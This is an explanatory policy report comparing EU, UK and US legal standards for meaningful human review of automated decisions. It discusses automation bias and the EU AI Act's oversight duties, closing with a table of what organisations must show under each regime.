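European data protection regulators set a test for human involvement in guidelines from 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and the review must be more than a "token gesture". The test closely resembles checking whether the reviewer has independent information and the power to refuse, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

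The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 that EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, opposes. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a later draft discussed by member states dropped the changes.

### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

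The new law allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British company whose reviewers turn out to be rubber-stamping automated decisions may therefore only have to add these safeguards, whereas an EU company without an applicable exception would have to stop making decisions that way.

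### The United States

California's privacy regulator has written one of the most precise definitions of human involvement. Under regulations it completed in September 2025, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the system's output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business must tell people beforehand if it uses a system for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, without a reviewer who meets all three conditions. It must also explain the system's role on request and usually let people opt out. Businesses already using such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The second condition, reviewing other information, is the hardest to meet as a mere formality, because a reviewer who sees only the score does not meet it.

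Some states have stricter rules for health insurers. Since January 2025, California has barred software from denying care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's clinical history and circumstances. In Arizona, a law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing denials in batches without opening the records, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would be hard to reconcile with either law.

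The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. Congress exempted certain software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In guidance from 2022, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when clinicians have little time to decide. In January 2026, it revised the guidance to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

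The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the reasons, but medical students in a study by Lyell and colleagues still missed errors when they had a reference at hand.

In a 2024 memorandum to federal agencies, the White House budget office said that training for AI operators should combat automation bias. The April 2025 memorandum that replaced it still requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI, and to provide suitable human oversight.

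### Whether a duty of awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the AI Act's awareness duty as a simple notification requirement, which a paragraph in a manual would satisfy. They argue that this reading is wrong because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so someone has to assess whether the measures worked. The training experiments support their concern, since explaining automation bias to students reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

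The wording also leaves out measures that reduce errors without making reviewers more aware of automation bias. A lighter workload may be one such measure.

There is a reasonable case for the present wording, and Laux and Ruschemeier make part of it themselves. Researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias and how to remedy it, and a measure that suits a border post may be useless in a hospital. A law that prescribed particular measures for every high-risk system could soon be out of date. A duty only to reduce automation bias could also push providers to design systems that make people reject too much good advice, which would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about.

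The Act makes it hard to assign responsibility for automation bias because it mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. The provider controls the design of the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and most of the training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the training and support required by Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, which would make deployers responsible for the causes they control. This reading is sensible, but a court could conclude that lawmakers deliberately left automation bias out of Article 26.

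Article 14 places no duty on the individual reviewer. That seems right, because merely telling people they are responsible may not make them check more.

Enforcement will be difficult whoever is responsible. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine records, such as how long each decision took. Sometimes the right decision is also in dispute. In one of their examples, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but inviting one more woman would raise it to 100%. A reviewer who accepts the list may have deferred to the system or may have reasonably decided that the gap meant little.

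Some systems will be exempt from the duty. A provider can decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system anyway, and that the provider makes this decision itself, with no authority checking it beforehand.

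### Whether the law should require testing

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, and that tests of compliance will be complex. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will want to require it for every high-risk system, given the cost. They propose a cheaper alternative, in which experts keep an up-to-date checklist of the causes of automation bias and its remedies.

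A checklist can show that reviewers have time, information and authority, but not that they catch errors. Testing whether they do is costly, which is a good reason to limit it to systems whose errors do serious harm, and to divide the work. A small deployer may never be able to seed enough errors for a precise test, but a provider could run one with typical users. The deployer could then run a smaller test to find out whether its own staff do much worse.

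Any legal standard for such tests would also have to count the correct outputs that reviewers reject.

### What an organisation would have to show

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the people responsible for human oversight to have the necessary training, authority and support. Organisations often have less evidence of this than they think. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart may show who is responsible, but not whether that person meets these requirements.

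Complying with one law does not guarantee complying with another. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met all their oversight duties under the AI Act.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the organisation would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, AI literacy | In force | Measures that support the AI literacy of staff who use AI |
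| AI Act, Article 14 (providers) | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | A design that people can oversee effectively, and measures that keep them aware of automation bias |
| AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | Same dates | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | That a person with authority considered all the relevant data and the score did not largely settle the outcome; otherwise, an exception and its safeguards |
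| UK automated decision rules | In force | Meaningful human involvement; otherwise, information, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| California privacy regulations | Existing users must comply by January 1, 2027 | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision; otherwise, notice, an explanation and usually an opt-out |
| California and Arizona health insurance laws | In force | That a qualified clinician considered the individual case before the insurer denied care |
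| FDA exemption for clinical software | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 | That clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation |
| US federal agency rules | In force | Trained and assessed operators, and human oversight suited to the use |
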